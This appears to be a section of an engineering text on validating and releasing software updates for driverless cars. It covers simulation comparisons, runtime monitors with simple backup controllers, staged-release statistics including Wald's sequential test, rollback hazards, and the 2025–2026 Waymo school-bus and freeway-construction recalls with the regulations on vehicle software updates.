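Simulation is better for comparing versions than for estimating their absolute failure rates, because some of its errors affect both versions equally. Suppose the old version has ten collisions per million miles and the new one has eight. If the simulator triples both rates, to 30 and 24, it still correctly shows that the update reduces collisions by 20%.

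Developers can also give both versions the same scenarios, so that neither gets easier ones by chance, and then examine every case in which only the new version crashes. For this reason, Kusano and colleagues prefer a fixed suite to one that keeps generating new scenarios for the software under test. But when Waymo repeated its tests about ten times with the same software, the collision score for a group of scenarios typically varied by up to 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group. In an average group of about 370, that is five or six scenarios, so an increase of two or three collisions could be due to chance.

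Simulator errors do not cancel out in a comparison if they affect one version more than the other. If the new version brakes hard more often than the old one, simulated drivers who react too slowly will hit it more often. The simulator might then report 30 collisions for the old version and 32 for the new one, and the developers would reject a real improvement. A comparison also cannot reveal a regression in a situation that the test suite omits.

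Estimating an absolute failure rate requires a much more accurate simulator than comparing two software versions, because in a comparison the simulator's errors can cancel. The simulator must include the important scenarios in their real proportions and give the right chance of a crash in each. If it underestimates the chance of a crash after another car cuts in sharply by a factor of three, running more simulations will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

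Developers can partly correct a simulator's predictions by comparing them with the record in service. If the simulator predicted two minor collisions per million miles for each of the last ten releases and the cars had three, its next prediction is probably too low as well. Developers cannot correct predictions of fatal crashes this way, because cars rarely drive far enough on a single release to have any.

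## Backup controllers, staged release and rollback

Some regressions will get past every test and simulation, but engineers can limit the harm. A simple backup controller can take over when the changed software malfunctions. A company can also install an update on a few vehicles first and go back to the old version if something goes wrong.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) illustrates the idea of a backup controller with sorting. A student has a slow sorting program that is known to be correct and a fast one that may contain faults. The student runs the fast program first and checks whether the result is in order, which is easy. If it isn't, the student runs the slow program. As long as the fast program can only rearrange the items, the final result is always correct and usually arrives quickly, even though nobody has verified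 the fast program.

A car that has hit a lorry cannot try again, so on the road the backup has to take over while it can still succeed. A *runtime monitor*, a separate component that watches the system in operation, decides when. Suppose a neural network is driving at 15 metres per second towards a stopped lorry. The backup does nothing but brake, at 6 metres per second squared. The monitor measures the gap every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, so if the monitor leaves the network in charge at one check, the car may not start slowing for another 0.4 seconds. In the worst case, the network accelerates throughout that time as hard as the car allows, say at 3 metres per second squared:

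distance before braking = 15 × 0.4 + ½ × 3 × 0.4² = 6.2 metres

speed when braking begins = 15 + 3 × 0.4 = 16.2 metres per second

braking distance = 16.2² / (2 × 6) = 21.9 metres

The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup at any check where the gap is 28.1 metres or less.

This calculation assumes nothing about the network's commands except that the car can physically carry them out. Developers can therefore retrain the network without redoing the proof, which covers only the monitor, the switch, the backup and the car.

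The proof depends on keeping those parts separate. The network must not be able to delay the monitor or overwrite its data, and the monitor must not rely on the network to measure the gap. The car also has to behave as the engineers assumed. If an update lets the car accelerate faster, 28.1 metres is no longer enough. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared, it would need 50 metres, and if it switched at 28.1 metres it could hit the lorry at about 26 mph.

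Aircraft makers use the same arrangement. Sha describes the Boeing 777, which backs up its sophisticated normal flight controller with a simpler secondary one that uses control laws taken from the older 747. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, calls the approach *run-time assurance*. A safety monitor watches a complex function and switches control to a recovery function if the aircraft is about to exceed its safe limits. The monitor, switch and recovery function need evidence strong enough for the severity of the hazard, but weaker evidence is acceptable for the complex function.

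### What a monitor does to the failure rate

Suppose the network fails dangerously 10⁻⁴ times per hour, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those failures. If the backup always works, the rate of dangerous failures for the whole system is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This gains a factor of 1,000 only if the monitor misses just 1 in 1,000 of the failures that the network has in service. Suppose engineers measured the miss rate by feeding the network corrupted images on clear days, but 5% of its failures in service happen in fog so thick that the monitor's sensor is blind too. The monitor then misses all of those failures and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, or 5.1% altogether, so the system fails 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, 51 times the claimed rate.

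An update can therefore improve the network but make the whole system less safe. Suppose retraining halves the network's failure rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour by removing failures that the monitor would have caught. If the monitor now misses 1 in 100 of the remaining failures, because a larger share of them happen in fog, the system's failure rate rises from 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The proof about the lorry still holds for every gap that the monitor can measure. But the miss rate applies to only one version of the network, so it needs measuring again after each retraining.

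To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than 1 in 1,000 network failures, engineers need to observe about 3,000 failures, all caught, by the zero-failure rule. At 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, 3,000 failures would take 30 million hours to occur naturally, as long as it would take to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour without analysing the monitor. Analysing the monitor separately saves testing time only if engineers can produce failures faster than they happen in service, usually by injecting them in a simulator, and if the injected failures resemble real ones.

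False alarms can also cause crashes. If the monitor stops the car needlessly once every 100 hours, and one such stop in 100,000 causes a serious crash, needless stops cause 10⁻⁷ serious crashes per hour, the same rate assumed for failures the monitor misses.

### Hazards without a monitor or a fallback

A monitor works best when the hazard is a physical quantity that a simple sensor can measure, such as height above the ground or distance to a solid object. Radar can detect an object ahead without identifying it. But some hazards depend on what the object is. A car must stay behind a stopped school bus even if the lane beside it is clear, and a monitor that checks only for collisions would not stop the car from passing. A monitor that recognised buses and their flashing lights would need its own perception system, which would have much the same difficulties as the network.

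Giving the backup controller a different kind of sensor or a separately trained network helps, but the main and backup controllers may still fail together, as separately written versions of ordinary programs do.

The other requirement is a safe state to fall back on. A reactor can shut down, and a truck in a mine can usually stop where it is. An airliner has to keep flying, so its backup must be able to fly and land it. A car can stop, but stopping in a live freeway lane or on a level crossing is dangerous. A backup that can reach the hard shoulder has to detect the traffic and steer through it, which may make the backup too complex to verify.

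Some companies use people as the fallback. A driverless car can stop and ask a remote worker what to do, but the worker can make mistakes too, as one did in Austin in January 2026.

### Staged release as a statistical test

In a *staged release*, a company gives an update to a small part of its fleet and extends it to more vehicles only if the results are acceptable. Unlike in shadow mode, the new version is driving, so the company can observe the consequences of the software's actions.

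Suppose 100 cars each drive 200 miles a day for 14 days on the new version without an incident, for a total of 280,000 miles. Dividing by 3, as in the zero-failure rule, gives 95% confidence that the rate is at most one incident per 93,000 miles. This is a weak result, because human drivers in Waymo's areas have about one injury crash of any severity per 265,000 miles. The pilot would have to run for 40 days without such a crash to show, at the same confidence, that the new version is no worse than human drivers.

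Larger stages give much stronger evidence. The table assumes a fleet of 3,000 cars, stages of one week, and an update that causes one extra incident per 500,000 miles:

| Cars with the update | Miles in the week | Rate supported if nothing happens | Chance that the regression causes an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42,000 | One per 14,000 miles | 8% |
| 300 | 420,000 | One per 140,000 miles | 57% |
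| 3,000 | 4.2 million | One per 1.4 million miles | over 99% |

There is a 60% chance that the regression causes an incident before the update reaches the whole fleet. If nobody notices the regression, it will cause about eight more incidents in the last stage alone. Staging therefore protects well against frequent failures but poorly against rare ones, which include most fatal failures.

The first cars to get the update should also encounter the situations it might affect. In a July pilot, they would encounter few school buses, however many miles they drove. Ideally, the company picks the cars at random and keeps others on the old version in the same cities at the same time, so that a snowstorm affects both groups. For example, the groups might drive equally far and have 12 incidents in total, ten of them on the new version. If both versions were equally safe, the probability of ten or more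 being on the new version would be 79/4,096, or about 2%.

### When to stop

Checking an update every week raises the risk of a false alarm. If a company judges each week's data separately, with a 5% false alarm rate per check, a harmless update has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm over ten weeks.

Explaining away an incident and restarting the pilot with the same software is more dangerous than a false alarm, which only causes delay. A version that has one incident per 93,000 miles has a 5% chance of finishing the 14-day pilot without one. If the company allows itself ten attempts, the chance that at least one finishes without an incident is 40%, and reporting only that attempt would be misleading.

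The *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows the company to look as often as it likes. Suppose one incident per million miles is acceptable and two are not. The company keeps a running score:

score = 0.69 × incidents − millions of miles driven

The company halts the release if the score reaches 2.94 and widens it if the score falls to −2.94. These limits keep the chance of either wrong decision to about 5%. Each incident adds 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to the score because incidents are twice as likely at the worse rate. Five incidents in the first half-million miles give a score of 2.97, so the company halts the release at once. On average, the test takes about seven million miles if the update is bad and nine million if it is acceptable. A fixed-length test with the same error rates takes about 17 million.

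Even with no incidents, the 100 cars would need almost five months to reach −2.94, so a company that releases software every few weeks cannot run this test on a small pilot. The company can also use evidence not included in the score. For example, if a car drives past a bus while children are getting off, engineers should find out why before widening the release, whatever the score.

### The Waymo school bus recall

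In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo gave this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The older feature became dangerous because its input had changed, and change impact analysis is meant to find distant effects of this kind.

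| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release, and deploys it broadly in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it. Waymo later identifies this as the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to issue a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
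| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already have the fix |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

The federal investigation followed an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault and knew of 12 related traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November.

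Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so the rate was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, the 280,000-mile pilot would have had a 79% chance of finishing without a citation. Waymo's monitoring was more sensitive than a count of citations, since it picked up the September event, which had not led to one. But by the time engineers traced the cause in October, the release was already on most of the fleet.

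The Austin school district wanted Waymo's cars off the road when children were travelling. According to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place, and the district wrote on 20 November that five incidents had occurred since then. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, because installation only began on 5 November. Waymo refused to suspend service. When it announced the recall, it maintained that its fixes were sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

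Incidents continued after 17 November. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations between the start of the school year and mid-January. At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause, an error by the human fallback. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus that was loading pupils and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

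NHTSA opened its query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

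A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA has withheld the total number of incidents. Without that total, outsiders cannot tell whether incidents became less frequent after the fix. If there had been ten in the two months before the fix and 20 in the ten months after it, two-thirds would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from five to two. Waymo would still not have solved the whole problem.

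Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. If the cars met many buses between August and November, the lack of citations is some evidence of improvement, but Waymo would have to publish the number of encounters to show how much.

### The ethics of testing on public roads

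Unlike a driverless car's passengers, children getting off a bus have not chosen to be near the car, and they do not know which software version it is running. Medical researchers, who face a similar problem when they test a new drug, ask for consent and often appoint an independent board that can stop the trial. A company cannot ask every pedestrian for consent, but it could publish its stopping rules beforehand and give somebody outside the company the power to apply them.

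The argument for releasing updates quickly is that delay also harms people. If a new version would prevent ten injuries a month, an extra month of testing means ten more injuries. Someone has to be exposed to the new version first, and a staged release keeps that group small. Waymo considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, and the five other vehicles in Austin suggest that such violations are common.

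Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers helps in judging whether the whole service should continue. It is a weaker answer to the school district, which had asked for something much narrower. Waymo could have kept its cars off the road for a few hours on school days until there was evidence that the fix worked. That would have meant fewer rides and might have put more human drivers around the buses, but it would have removed the risk from a fault that Waymo already knew about.

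### Rollback and its hazards

*Rollback* means reinstalling an earlier version, as airlines did with the A320. It suits a regression with a known starting date, like the school bus fault, which first appeared in the August release. Waymo repaired the new version instead, and updated the last car 18 days after the decision. Returning to the previous release might have been faster, but the cars would have lost the August release's other improvements.

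Old software can also be dangerous if the rest of the system has changed. Suppose the old version of the oil-pressure computer's software stored its three-second delay as 3 seconds, and an update stores it as 3,000 milliseconds. After a rollback, the old program reads 3,000 as seconds and waits 50 minutes before warning the pilots. Rollback can also break other components that have come to depend on the new version's messages. It also reopens security holes, which attackers may have learned about from the update that closed them.

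Developers need to test the downgrade as well as the upgrade, on the combination of components that the vehicle will have. Many devices keep the old program in a second area of memory and return to it automatically if the new one does not start. This protects against a failed installation but not against a program that starts normally and drives badly.

Rollback does not help if every earlier version has the same fault. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's recall covered systems dating back to March 2022, so there was no obvious fault-free version to reinstall. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

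The problem continued after the update. Waymo cars were involved in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California banned the cars from its freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed a new recall, which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

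Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in those incidents and was still developing a remedy in late November. A second recall, filed the same day, concerned officers directing traffic by hand and followed a collision. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

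Keeping cars off freeways is often a better interim measure than rollback, because it removes the hazard without relying on another version of the software. It works only if the company knows where the fault matters. Waymo could block freeways on a map, but it could not avoid stopped school buses this way because they may appear on almost any street.

### Rules for updates and reporting

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, sets rules for vehicle software updates in countries that apply it, including the European Union's members. A manufacturer must have an audited system for managing updates. Before each update, it must identify the vehicles that will receive it, check that the update is compatible with their hardware and other software, and assess whether it affects safety or anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back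 to the authority that granted it. Identification numbers let inspectors check which approved software a vehicle is running.

If an over-the-air update fails or stops partway through installation, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement does not cover a regression that emerges weeks after installation. The regulation does not set a failure rate for the new version or a number of miles for a staged release, so two manufacturers could comply with very different amounts of evidence.

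The UN's newer rules for automated driving systems, whose text a specialist working party approved in January 2026, go further. They require manufacturers to have a safety case and an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles in service, and report safety problems to the authorities. An update would then have to fit into a safety case that the manufacturer keeps current as evidence comes in.

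The United States does not apply these UN regulations. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before installing an update. The regulator therefore acts mostly afterwards, through investigations and recalls. An NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, the serious ones within five days. It does not require a report when a car illegally passes a school bus without a crash. In Austin, much of the evidence of these violations came from cameras on the buses.
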